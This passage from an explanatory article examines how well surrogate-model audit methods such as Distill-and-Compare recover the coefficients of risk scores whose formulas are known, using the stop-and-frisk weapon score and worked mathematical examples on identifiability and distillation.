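# Testing model-audit methods on risk scores of known form

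## Risk scores, surrogate models and what it means to recover a coefficient

A risk score is a number that a model or formula assigns to a person or case to express how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant being arrested again, a borrower defaulting or a patient having a stroke. The oldest risk scores are sums simple enough to do by hand. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents an algorithm for building such scores, traces them back about a century to Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and demographics and used the total as a guide to their chances on parole. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) defines this type of score as a linear model that people can calculate by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few small numbers. Courts, lenders and hospitals still use many of them. A hand-specified score is one whose inputs and weights someone has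 written down in full, such as three points for one item and one point for another. Other risk scores come from machine-learned models that have no short formula.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes the risk models used in high-stakes decisions as typically "proprietary or opaque", and adds that commercial owners often won't allow unrestricted querying, let alone release the form of the model or its training data. An outside auditor who wants to know which factors raise or lower such a score therefore has to work from its outputs. One common method is to fit a simple, readable model to the scores and read the rule off that model. Outsiders cannot check whether this model's rule matches that of a secret score, so researchers test the method on scores whose rule they already know.

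### What an auditor may hold

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four kinds. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights, while grey-box access covers part of its inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Black-box access, or query access, lets the auditor only choose inputs and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that every audit should have at least that much.

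In practice, auditors often cannot query the model. Tan and colleagues assume the auditor has only a file of records that the model has already scored (the audit data), with the inputs, the scores and what later happened to each person. An auditor with query access can change one input and hold the rest fixed, while a file contains only the combinations that happened to occur. The file may also differ from the data the owner used to train the model, and it may lack inputs that the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica, for instance, got its data on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, through a public records request to a county that used the score, rather than from the company that made it.

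### Surrogates and fidelity

The model under examination is the audited model, and the readable model that an auditor fits to its outputs is the surrogate. Papers on distillation, the practice of training a small model to imitate a large one, call them the teacher and the student, or the mimic model. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the audited model's. Write $s_i$ for the score of record $i$, $m_i$ for the surrogate's output on that record, $\bar s$ for the mean score and $n$ for the number of records. The two usual measures are root mean squared error and R squared:

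$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (s_i-m_i)^2}{n}} \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (s_i-m_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

RMSE is in the score's own units, so an RMSE of 2 is large on a ten-point scale and small on a 500-point scale. R squared has no units. It is 1 for a surrogate that reproduces the scores exactly, 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for one that does worse. It depends on how much the scores vary in the records, so the same RMSE gives a lower R squared for a group of similar people than for a mixed group.

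Neither measure has an agreed pass mark. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations of AI models, and found that few of the measures offer a clear threshold for a good explanation. Both formulas also average over a finite set of records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this empirical fidelity with exact equivalence, where surrogate and teacher agree on every possible input. An auditor who has only a file of records can measure empirical fidelity but not exact equivalence.

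### What each method returns

An invented hospital score for readmission risk gives a patient three points for having diabetes and one point for being over 70.

A linear surrogate returns one weight for each input. It recovers the coefficients if these weights equal the ones the audited model uses, with zero for inputs the model does not use. Here the weights would be 3 for diabetes, 1 for age over 70, and 0 for sex, postcode and anything else in the file.

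An additive model is looser. Its output is still a sum of separate contributions, one for each input, but each contribution may follow a curve, the feature shape, instead of a straight line, so that risk could rise until age 30 and fall after it. Some versions add terms for interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Tan and colleagues use a version of this kind:

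$$\text{output} = b + c_1(x_1) + c_2(x_2) + \dots + c_{12}(x_1,x_2) + \dots$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $c_1$ is the feature shape of the first input, and $c_{12}$ is the interaction between the first and second inputs. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is the logarithm of the odds. The audited model may have interactions that the surrogate has no terms for. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) showed that different explanation methods represent these non-additive parts differently, so two methods can return different curves for the same model even if neither has a programming error.

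LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered versions of a patient's record, runs the audited model on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The simple model's weights should hold for records close to the original but may fail elsewhere.

SHAP is a method for computing Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretability, explains that for a linear model, an input's SHAP value is the input multiplied by its coefficient, minus the average of that product over the data. If a fifth of the hospital's patients have diabetes, a diabetic patient gets a SHAP value of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 for diabetes, and a patient without it gets −0.6. The coefficient, 3, is the difference between these two values.

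Partial dependence returns the average prediction at each value of a chosen input. In the formula given by *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, from the same textbook, $x_S$ is the chosen input and $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for all the other inputs of record $i$:

$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\left(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\right)$$

For the hospital score, setting diabetes to "yes" in every record and then to "no" gives average outputs that differ by 3. When inputs are correlated, these averages include patients who are unlikely or impossible.

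LIME, partial dependence and the general form of SHAP all require a model's outputs on altered records. An auditor who has only a file cannot get those outputs from the audited model, so they can run these methods only on a surrogate fitted beforehand.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An audit that uses a surrogate model involves three separate questions: whether the surrogate reproduces the audited model's outputs, whether it represents the rule that the audited model uses, and whether that rule holds in the world. Answering yes to one does not settle either of the others.

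Suppose the hospital's file also records insulin use, and that in this file all the diabetic patients and no others take insulin. The auditor does not know the formula and fits a surrogate that adds three points for insulin and one for age over 70.

| Patient | Diabetes | Insulin | Over 70 | Actual score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 3 | 3 |
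| C | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| E (not in the file) | yes | no | no | 3 | 0 |

The surrogate fits the file perfectly, with an RMSE of 0 and an R squared of 1, yet it uses an input that the score does not. It gives the wrong score for patient E, who manages diabetes by diet, but the file contains no such patient. Diabetes and insulin have matching values for every patient in the file, so any pair of weights for them that adds up to three would fit equally well. A weight is identifiable when the available data determine it uniquely. Here, the weight for age is identifiable, but the weight for diabetes is not. An auditor with query access could determine the weight for diabetes with a single query, by submitting patient E.

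Researchers check a surrogate's outputs far more often than its rule. Among the publications that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed, 34 proposed ways to compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's, and 3 proposed ways to compare how the two models arrive at them. The distinction also matters for much larger models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, found that models can agree in their predictions without agreeing about which parts of the input mattered. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for, so an auditor who wants to report a coefficient would need to validate the coefficient itself.

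A rule that fits a model's predictions well may not fit the real outcomes as well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions with an R squared of 0.92. Against the real costs, its R squared was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on the costs themselves.

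The shortfall from 0.78 to 0.67 must come from errors in the network's predictions or from details of the fitting, because if the network predicted the average cost for every kind of patient correctly, its best linear copy would also be the best linear model of the costs. The result therefore doesn't show that copies do worse in general. For an audit, the copy should reproduce the model's errors. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh found fidelity of about 0.65 both in the middle income range, where the network had been trained, and among the highest-income tenth. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range but better in the top tenth, a change that fidelity alone could not have revealed.

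An auditor needs outcome data to learn about the world. Tan and colleagues fit an outcome model, a second model of the same kind as the surrogate, to what happened instead of to the score, and compare the two models input by input. Where they differ, the score may depend on an input in a way that the outcomes don't justify. That inference depends on how well the surrogate recovers the audited model's rule.

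### Kinds of known truth

To test that question, researchers need to audit a model about which they know something for certain. They have found several ways to get such a model, and what they know about it varies a good deal from one way to another.

| What the testers know | How they know it | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| The full formula | They write the score or take a published one | Whether real secret scores are anything like it |
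| The list of inputs | The score's owner publishes it | The weights, and whether the list is accurate |
| The function behind the training data | They generate the data, then train a model on it | Whether the model learned that function |
| A planted change | They alter a trained model | How the rest of the model works |
| Instilled weights | They train a model to weigh inputs by chosen amounts | How exactly the training took |

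Only the full formula lets a tester mark every coefficient right or wrong. It permits a white-box check, which tests an explanation method on a model whose workings can be read directly. Such a test is less realistic, however, because a score that fits on one line seldom needs an audit. A model trained on data generated from a known function is more realistic, but it may have learned something other than that function. An explanation that disagrees with the function could then still describe the model correctly. A tester can instead plant a flaw, which means deliberately adding a known fault to a model to see whether an auditor finds it. The tester then knows that the flaw is in the model, but the rest of the model remains opaque. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) is a recent test of this kind.

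Surrogates have been tested this way less than other explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues counted 119 publications that proposed evaluation against data with known answers, 50 of them with synthetic data, and 12 that proposed white-box checks. They found neither approach aimed at surrogates, and suggest the reason is that several equivalent surrogates may exist, which makes it hard to name the correct one. The insulin example has this problem.

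### Controls, and why an easy test is lopsided

A hand-specified risk score can serve as both a positive and a negative control for an audit method, because its formula is known. A working method must recover the weight of each input in the formula (the positive control) and find no effect for any other input (the negative control). Tan and colleagues fitted a surrogate model to a three-input score for weapon possession in police stops, and it returned the correct weight for each of the three inputs and zero for all the others.

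An audit method needs to be tested both on inputs that affect the score and on inputs that don't (the negative control). A method that spreads weight over everything correlated with the score will find each input that matters, but it will also flag some that don't. A method that shrinks weights hard towards zero will avoid those false positives but may miss a small real effect. The randomisation tests that Dembinsky and colleagues describe are similar to the negative control. Testers scramble a network's internal weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it never depended on what the network had learned.

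Most known scores are easy cases, with few inputs and no interactions. Anyone who trusts a method on a large hidden model would expect it to handle a three-line formula, so a failure there weakens the case for trusting it. A pass is less informative because many bad methods would pass too.

Failing the easy test is much stronger evidence than passing it. As an invented example, suppose a method that works on real secret scores passes the test 99% of the time, a method that doesn't work on them passes 90% of the time, and the two possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. A pass raises the probability that the method works from 50% to about 52%, while a failure lowers it to about 9%. A pass would be much stronger evidence if the test were hard enough that most unsound methods failed it.

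The argument assumes that when a method gives a wrong answer, the method is at fault. But if a surrogate fitted to the hospital file put the three points on insulin instead of diabetes, the coefficient would be wrong because the data couldn't distinguish the two, not because of the fitting. Testers have to establish that a weight is identifiable from the data before they count a wrong answer against the method.

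## A score known in full: the stop-and-frisk test

Tan and colleagues used the weapon score to test their audit method, Distill-and-Compare, which compares a surrogate model with an outcome model fitted to the same data.

### How Distill-and-Compare works

The surrogate is an additive model built from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one input, or a pair of inputs if the auditor allows interactions, and the trees for an input add up to its feature shape. Training directly targets fidelity by reducing the square of the RMSE. Tan and colleagues give the surrogate every input in the file, including race, sex and anything else the owner may have left out of the score. A flat feature shape for race is some evidence that the score does not depend on race.

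The outcome model has the same form and uses the same records and inputs, but it predicts what happened. Write $o_i=1$ if the event occurred for record $i$ and $0$ if it did not, and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives it. Training raises the average log-likelihood:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[o_i\log p_i+(1-o_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Both models are additive so that the auditor can subtract one from the other, input by input. At age 50, for example, the auditor subtracts age's contribution to the outcome model from its contribution to the surrogate. There is no obvious way to do this with two random forests or two neural networks.

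Using the same form and the same file for both models has a second purpose. In an earlier version of the paper, *Auditing Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation With Side Information* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues hoped that the two models would make similar mistakes, which would largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Tan and colleagues also say that when the two curves for an input agree, the auditor can be more confident that the surrogate is faithful. That inference is weaker if the models tend to share mistakes, because the curves may agree partly because both models are wrong in the same way.

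Before fitting anything, the auditor checks the score's scale. The outcome model works in log-odds, so the comparison needs scores that rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. Some scores don't meet this condition. The Chicago police score, for example, is nearly flat against outcomes below 350 and then rises sharply. The owner may have stretched part of the scale on purpose, or the audit data may differ from the data behind the score. Tan and colleagues assume that a higher score should always mean a higher risk, fit a smooth rising curve that converts scores into log-odds, and train the surrogate on the converted scores.

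This calibration can undo a distortion, but it can also change the rule. Suppose an owner's score is a sum of points, and risk barely rises from a score of 0 to 1 but rises steeply from 3 to 4. After conversion, an input worth one point has a small effect on its own and a large effect in a case that already has three points. The surrogate would then need an interaction that the owner's formula does not contain, and its weights would be in log-odds instead of points.

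The drafts dealt with scale in other ways. For its comparison, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues) divides each input's curve by that curve's standard deviation. Tripling the weight of a yes-or-no input leaves the scaled curve unchanged, so the comparison cannot show the size of a coefficient. The 2017 version instead multiplies a whole model by a single factor, which preserves the ratios between weights.

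To tell a real difference between two curves from noise, Tan and colleagues refit both models many times. They set aside 15% of the records for testing and split the rest into 70% for training and 15% for validation. They repeat the inner split several times for each test set, then repeat the whole procedure with new test sets. The variation between test sets gives a variance for each curve ($V_s$ for the surrogate, $V_o$ for the outcome model) and a covariance $C$, because both models learned from the same records. If $d$ is the difference between the curves at some value of an input, its 95% confidence interval is

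$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{V_s+V_o-2C}$$

Where an interval excludes zero, the score and the outcomes seem to disagree. Each interval is for one value of one input, so an auditor who checks many intervals should expect a few to exclude zero by chance. The variance estimate tends to be too high, which makes these false alarms rarer.

### Where the weights came from

The weapon score comes from *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016), a study of stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of briefly detaining people on suspicion and sometimes searching them. After each stop, the officer ticks the reasons for it on a form. The study covers about 760,000 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. In 2011 and 2012, officers found a weapon in only about 3% of these stops.

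Goel and colleagues' full statistical model had 7,705 variables, counting interactions, so no officer could work it out on the street. They therefore fitted a much smaller logistic regression, which adds up weights to give log-odds. Its inputs were 18 reasons for a stop, the 77 police precincts and three types of location (public housing, public transport and everywhere else). They did not allow negative weights for the reasons, because they thought a reason for suspicion should never lower the estimated chance of a weapon. Without this constraint, several weights were negative, but the predictions were only slightly better.

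Thirteen of the 18 reasons got a weight of exactly zero, including "furtive movements", one of the more subjective boxes on the form. Goel and colleagues rounded the other five weights to the nearest whole number.

| Reason for the stop | Fitted weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 2.6 | 3 |
| Sight or sound of a crime | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bulge in clothing | 0.6 | 1 |
| Investigation already under way | 0.1 | 0 |
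| Report from a witness | 0.1 | 0 |

Rounding changed the proportions between the weights. A suspicious object counts for more than four times as much as a bulge in the regression but only three times as much in the score. The correct answer for an audit is still 3, 1 and 1, because those weights produce the score. A surrogate that returned 2.6, 0.8 and 0.6 would misdescribe the score, even though it would closely match the regression.

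The rule that Goel and colleagues proposed combines the points with a separate threshold for each area, derived from the unrounded precinct and location weights. An officer would add up the points and make the stop only if the total reached the local threshold. They estimated that this rule would find half the weapons with 8% of the stops, compared with 6% for the full model. A version with one threshold for the whole city did considerably worse.

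Tan and colleagues dropped the area terms and kept the three reasons:

$$s = 3\times\text{object} + 1\times\text{activity} + 1\times\text{bulge}$$

Each reason is 1 if the officer ticked it and 0 if not, so the score is a whole number from 0 to 5. A stop for a bulge alone scores 1, and a stop for a suspicious object and a bulge scores 4.

### What the surrogate returned

Tan and colleagues calculated this score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the surrogate 40 inputs. It returned weights of 3, 1 and 1 for the three reasons in the formula and zero for the other 37 inputs.

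They also fitted three other kinds of model to the score, and all four kinds to the outcomes. For the outcome models, they reported the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Kind of model | RMSE as a copy of the score (scale 0–5) | AUC as a predictor of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
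| Linear | 0.00 ± 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.84 ± 0.020 |
| Additive | 0.00 ± 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 ± 0.020 |
| Additive with interactions | 0.00 ± 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 ± 0.020 |
| Random forest | 0.01 ± 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.87 ± 0.024 |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of many large decision trees, copied the score least exactly. It had the highest AUC for the outcome, but the margin was within the error. The 2017 version attributes the forest's lower fidelity to its noisiness. The forest's RMSE was still only 0.01 on a five-point scale, so rounding its outputs would give the correct score for almost every stop.

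But the forest consists of many branching questions and has no explicit weights, so no number in it corresponds to the three points for a suspicious object. To find that number, an auditor would have to run another method on the forest, such as partial dependence, and would then need to know whether that method could be trusted. Both the forest and the additive model would pass a fidelity check, but the auditor could read the rule directly only from the additive model.

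Even for a readable surrogate, a small RMSE does not guarantee correct weights, because rare inputs hardly affect the RMSE. Suppose a score added one point for something that officers recorded in one stop out of 10,000, or about 13 of the stops in this file. A surrogate that ignored this input but was otherwise perfect would have an RMSE of about 0.01, the same as the forest's. Tan and colleagues could rule out such an error because they knew the formula and compared the weights directly.

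### What made the test easy

The score contained no noise because Tan and colleagues calculated it by formula. Two stops with the same three boxes ticked always got the same score. Real scores are often less regular. Lending Club, whose loan grades Tan and colleagues also audited, says it refreshes its models periodically, so two identical applicants could get different grades in different years.

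The score and the inputs also came from the same form. Goel and colleagues warn that officers fill in these forms by hand and probably make mistakes. Those mistakes can distort an analysis of who carried a weapon, but they could not affect this test. If an officer ticked "suspicious bulge" by mistake, the score still included the point for it, and the surrogate was trained on the same wrong entry. In an audit of a working score, by contrast, the auditor's records may differ from those the owner used to calculate the score.

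The file contained every input the score uses, and the surrogate could express the rule exactly because the rule has no interactions. The three inputs are yes-or-no boxes, so the test did not use the main advantage of a tree-based additive model over a linear one, which is the ability to fit curves. The test did not need the calibration step either, because the score already rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome, as one would expect of points that began as weights in a logistic regression.

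The linear model's success was nearly guaranteed, because with no noise and no inputs that duplicate each other, only one set of weights fits perfectly. The additive model's success is slightly more informative, because that model builds its curves gradually, one small tree at a time. It could have stopped too early or spread some of the weight for a suspicious object over inputs that tend to occur with it. The 37 zeros show that it did neither.

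Goel and colleagues' complete rule would have been a harder test from the same source. It has 80 more terms, for precincts and types of location, with weights that are not whole numbers.

### Looking for inputs that the file lacks

The last step of Distill-and-Compare tests whether the audited model used inputs that are missing from the data. Suppose the stop data had no column for suspicious objects. In stops that involved one, the score would be about three points higher than the surrogate predicted. Those stops would also turn up weapons more often than the outcome model predicted. Both models' predictions would be too low on the same records, so their errors would be correlated.

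Tan and colleagues therefore measure each model's error on every record and calculate the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between the two sets of errors. If the 95% confidence interval includes zero, they conclude that the file probably isn't missing any important input. An interval clearly above zero suggests that it is. For the weapon score, the intervals were 0.00 to 0.01, −0.03 to 0.01 and −0.02 to 0.01. All three include zero, which is the correct result because nothing was missing.

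This result was almost inevitable, because the surrogate copied the score almost perfectly and its tiny numerical errors could not be expected to correlate with the outcome model's errors. Checking whether the test detects a missing input requires removing one, which Tan and colleagues did not do in the published paper or in either draft. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models* does not include the missing-input test, and the 2017 version applies it without deliberately withholding an input. Of the four scores in the published paper, only COMPAS gave a clearly positive correlation, and its inputs are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the test was right. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a missing input, is therefore unmeasured.

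A rough calculation suggests what a trial would find. Take the simplest case, in which the auditor withholds one yes-or-no input that is unrelated to all the others and the surrogate is otherwise perfect. Let $q$ be the share of stops with that input, $p$ the share of stops that turn up a weapon, and $d$ the difference the input makes to the chance of finding one. If $q$ and $p$ are both small, the correlation between the errors is about

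$$\rho = d\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

With $p$ at 3% and an invented $q$ of 2%, an input that raises the chance of a weapon by 20 percentage points has a correlation of 0.16, and one that raises it by half a point has a correlation of 0.004. The published Pearson interval for this score is about 0.01 wide, so the test should easily detect the stronger input but would probably miss the weaker one.

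The formula does not include the input's weight in the score. The surrogate's errors all come from the missing input, so changing the weight only rescales them, which does not change a correlation. The correlation depends on how well the input predicts the outcome. If the input does not predict the outcome at all, $d$ and the correlation are both zero, however many points the score gives for it. The test therefore cannot detect a missing input that the owner uses without good reason, which is the kind an auditor might most want to find. It may also miss an input that has a close stand-in in the file, because both models can use the stand-in instead.

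A positive correlation can also have other causes. If the score and the outcomes both depend on an interaction that neither additive model includes, both models will make errors on the same records even though the file is complete.

The missing trial would take little work. An auditor would delete the column for suspicious objects, refit both models, calculate the correlations, and repeat with the column for bulges. *Access Denied* (2025) removes inputs on purpose to study a different kind of audit. It measures how missing data affect estimates of fairness, including those made by an auditor who has to build a replica of the model. The damage from removing inputs depended on the combination of dataset and model, so a trial on the stop data would establish the power of Tan and colleagues' test for the weapon score but not for scores in general.

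## Mathematical results: when a surrogate must recover the coefficients and when it cannot

Tan and colleagues' linear surrogate was almost certain to recover the right weights for the weapon score, because algebra guarantees them under the conditions of that test. Mathematicians have proved related results for surrogates trained in other ways, and for partial dependence and LIME. These results help a tester tell whether a method went wrong or the data made a correct answer impossible for any method.

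One invented score will serve for most of them. A court gives each defendant three points for a prior conviction (P), one for being under 25 (A) and one for an earlier breach of bail (B):

$$S = 3P + A + B$$

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the score runs from 0 to 5.

### Why least squares returns the exact weights

Least squares chooses the constant and the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. If the court calculates every score by the formula, the true weights give errors of zero. No sum of squares can be lower, so the true weights are a best fit, though they may not be the only one.

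Write $X$ for the table of inputs, with one row per defendant and an extra column of ones for the constant. Write $w$ for the true weights, so that the scores are $s = Xw$. If some other weights $v$ also fit perfectly, then $X(v-w)=0$. The columns of $X$ are linearly independent when no column is a weighted sum of the others, and in that case the equation has only the solution $v=w$. The usual formula for least squares gives the same answer:

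$$v = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top s = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X w = w$$

Four defendants are enough to recover the coefficients of the court's score. One with none of the three inputs scores 0, which fixes the constant. One with only a prior conviction scores 3, and one with only A and one with only B each score 1. Likewise, 41 suitable stops would have fixed the constant and all 40 weights in the weapon test, including the 37 that are zero. The many thousands of extra records did not make the linear model's task harder.

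Real scores may contain noise. If $e$ is the noise, the fitted weights are $w + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top e$, and noise that is unrelated to the inputs averages out as the file grows. For a yes-or-no input that is present in a share $q$ of $n$ records and unrelated to the other inputs, the typical error in its weight is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With noise of half a point and 10,000 records, that comes to 0.017 for an input present in 10% of cases and 0.16 for one present in 0.1%. A cap on the score is a different matter. If the court never gave more than 4 points, the error would fall only on defendants with all three inputs, and more data would not remove it.

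### What a linear student learns from too few records

Many surrogates learn by gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and improves them in small steps. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked out where this process ends when teacher and student are both linear classifiers. For each record $x_i$, the teacher passes on a probability $y_i = \sigma(w_*^\top x_i)$, where $w_*$ is its weight vector and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The student starts with every weight at zero and trains on these probabilities by cross-entropy, the negative of the log-likelihood that Tan and colleagues use for their outcome model. With $n$ records, $d$ inputs and the records as the columns of a matrix $X$ (the table above turned on its side), the student's weights converge to

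$$\hat w = \begin{cases} w_* & \text{if } n \ge d\\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_* & \text{if } n < d\end{cases}$$

The second line is the projection of the teacher's weights $w_*$ onto the data span. The span is the set of all sums of multiples of the records, and the projection is the point in the span closest to $w_*$.

The reason is visible in the gradient, which is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\right)x_i$$

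Each training step therefore adds some multiple of each record to the weights. If the student's weights start at zero, they stay in the span of the records, where only one weight vector matches the teacher on every record. Phuong and Lampert show that the training loss falls to zero and that the distance between the student's weights and this vector shrinks with it.

Suppose the court's score is the teacher's log-odds, and the file holds two defendants. One has a prior conviction (P) and is under 25 (A), and the other has only a breach of bail (B). Their records, written as (P, A, B), are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every vector in the span of these records has equal weights on P and A, so projecting the court's weights, (3, 1, 1), onto the span gives the student's weights, (2, 2, 1). The student's scores for the two defendants, 4 and 1, are correct, but its weights on P and A are wrong.

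Adding thousands more defendants of the same two kinds would change nothing, even though $n$ would then be far larger than $d$. Phuong and Lampert need only count records because they assume the inputs have a probability density, as continuous measurements may have. Any $d$ records drawn from such a distribution are linearly independent with probability one. Yes-or-no inputs have no density, so a tester who uses them has to check that $d$ of the records are linearly independent.

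Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extend the theorem to a student that starts from any weights $w_0$. They needed it for a study of how to choose training examples for language models, which never start from zero. If $P_X$ stands for projection onto the data span, the student ends at

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X(w_*-w_0)$$

Training closes only the part of the gap that the data reveal, and the rest of the starting point survives. For the same two defendants:

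| | P | A | B | Score with P and A | Score with B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Student started at (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Student started at (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The last student model ranks youth above a prior conviction, even though its fidelity on the file is perfect. An auditor can check for this problem with little computation by refitting a gradient-trained surrogate from several starting points. If a weight changes between fits, it is not identifiable.

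A student can also recover the correct weights by luck. If A and B always occurred together in the file, a student whose weights start at zero would split their two points equally, giving each a weight of 1. These weights would be correct only because the court happens to give A and B the same number of points. The weapon score also has two inputs worth one point each. Unequal weights are safer in a test with overlapping inputs.

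Phuong and Lampert proved a similar theorem for deep linear networks, in which the student's weights are a product of several matrices. Such a student recovers the teacher exactly with enough data, and otherwise gets arbitrarily close to the projection, provided it starts near zero and meets some technical conditions. They separately analyze how often the student's classifications differ from the teacher's, because weights that are close need not give similar predictions.

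### Redundant categories

Files often record one fact in several columns. Suppose the court's file has a column O for being 25 or over, next to the column A for being under 25. Everyone falls into exactly one of the two groups, so A + O = 1, which is the column of ones. For any number $k$,

$$S = -k + 3P + (1+k)A + kO + B$$

With $k=0$ this is the court's formula. With $k=-1$ it gives no points for youth, takes one point from everyone aged 25 or over, and starts everyone at 1. Each defendant's score is the same in all these versions. A student trained from zero would converge to weights of about 0.67 for A and −0.33 for O, with a constant of 0.33, because that is the projection of zero onto the set of these equivalent formulas.

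A tester who checked each weight separately would count both age weights as wrong, even though the difference between them, which is what the court's rule fixes, is exactly 1 in every version. The tester should either compare differences or leave out one category as the reference. The same problem would arise twice in Goel and colleagues' full stop-and-frisk rule, once for precincts and once for types of location.

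In the hospital example, a single query could separate diabetes from insulin. But nobody can be both under 25 and over 25, so no query could separate the two age weights, and no defendant could receive a wrong score because of them.

Near-redundancy has milder effects. Suppose A and B are each present in half the records and agree in 99% of them. Least squares still returns weights of 1 and 1 from noise-free scores. With noise, the typical error in each weight is about five times what it would be if A and B were unrelated.

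### When the owner publishes only a category

Phuong and Lampert's student sees the teacher's probability for each record, which contains much more information than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose instead that the court publishes only whether a defendant is "high risk", meaning that S is at least 3. Defendants with a prior conviction score at least 3 and all others score at most 2, so the published label equals P.

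A least-squares surrogate fitted to this label gives P a weight of 1 and A and B weights of zero, with perfect fidelity. Query access would not help, because an auditor who submitted all eight possible defendants would learn only that the label equals P. A court that gave 3 points for P, 2 for A and half a point for B would publish the same labels.

Whether the surrogate has failed depends on whether the auditor treats the audited model's output as the label or the score. If judges see only the label, then age and bail history don't affect what they see, and the surrogate is correct to give both zero weight. If judges also see the score, the zero weights are badly misleading. A tester should therefore decide whether the weights are to describe the label or the score before fitting anything.

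### A missing input and a group marker

Next, the court publishes the full score but withholds B. The file includes a column R, which marks membership of a social group and isn't used in the formula. Membership is unrelated to P and A, but 40% of members have breached bail, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among both members and non-members, breaches are unrelated to P and A.

The surrogate can no longer see B. The best it can do is replace B by its average in each group, which is 0.1 + 0.3R:

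$$\text{surrogate} = 0.1 + 3P + A + 0.3R$$

The surrogate gives the group marker a weight of 0.3, even though the score's formula doesn't use it. In general, leaving out an input adds to each included input's weight the missing input's weight multiplied by the included input's coefficient in a regression that predicts the missing input from the included ones. If breaches were also 20 percentage points more common among defendants with a prior conviction within each group, the weight for P would be 3.2. A larger file doesn't correct the error, because it only makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

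If a tenth of defendants have a prior conviction, half are under 25 and half belong to the group, a surrogate without R has an R squared of 0.85, and adding R raises it to 0.87. An auditor who chose between the two surrogates by fidelity would choose the one with the false weight.

The 0.3 is still an accurate description of the scores, in that members of the group score 0.3 points higher on average than other defendants with the same prior record and age band. An auditor may have good reason to report this difference, and would be wrong only to present it as part of the court's formula. The weights on race in surrogates of COMPAS raise the same difficulty.

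The surrogate can also miss an input that the court does use. If the court subtracted 0.3 points for membership, the two effects would cancel and the surrogate would give R a coefficient of zero. So a coefficient of zero for a sensitive input doesn't show that the owner ignores it unless the file contains the other inputs that matter. An auditor with query access could avoid both errors by changing only R.

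### Scores that are not sums

So far the court's rule has been a sum. Suppose it publishes the square of the score instead. Because a yes-or-no input equals its own square, the result is

$$S^2 = 9P + A + B + 6PA + 6PB + 2AB$$

The last three terms are interactions. A surrogate with terms for pairs of inputs could reproduce the expression exactly, but an additive surrogate has to spread the interactions over the single inputs, in a way that depends on which people are in the data.

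Let the three inputs be independent, with P present in 10% of defendants and A and B in 50% each. Then one can rewrite the first interaction as

$$6PA = 3P + 0.6A - 0.3 + 6(P-0.1)(A-0.5)$$

The final product averages to zero among defendants with a prior conviction and among those without one, and likewise among younger and older defendants. It is therefore uncorrelated with anything that depends on a single input, and an additive surrogate cannot capture any of it. The other terms on the right are additive, so the surrogate absorbs them. Treating PB and AB in the same way gives

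$$\text{best additive fit} = -1.1 + 15P + 2.6A + 2.6B$$

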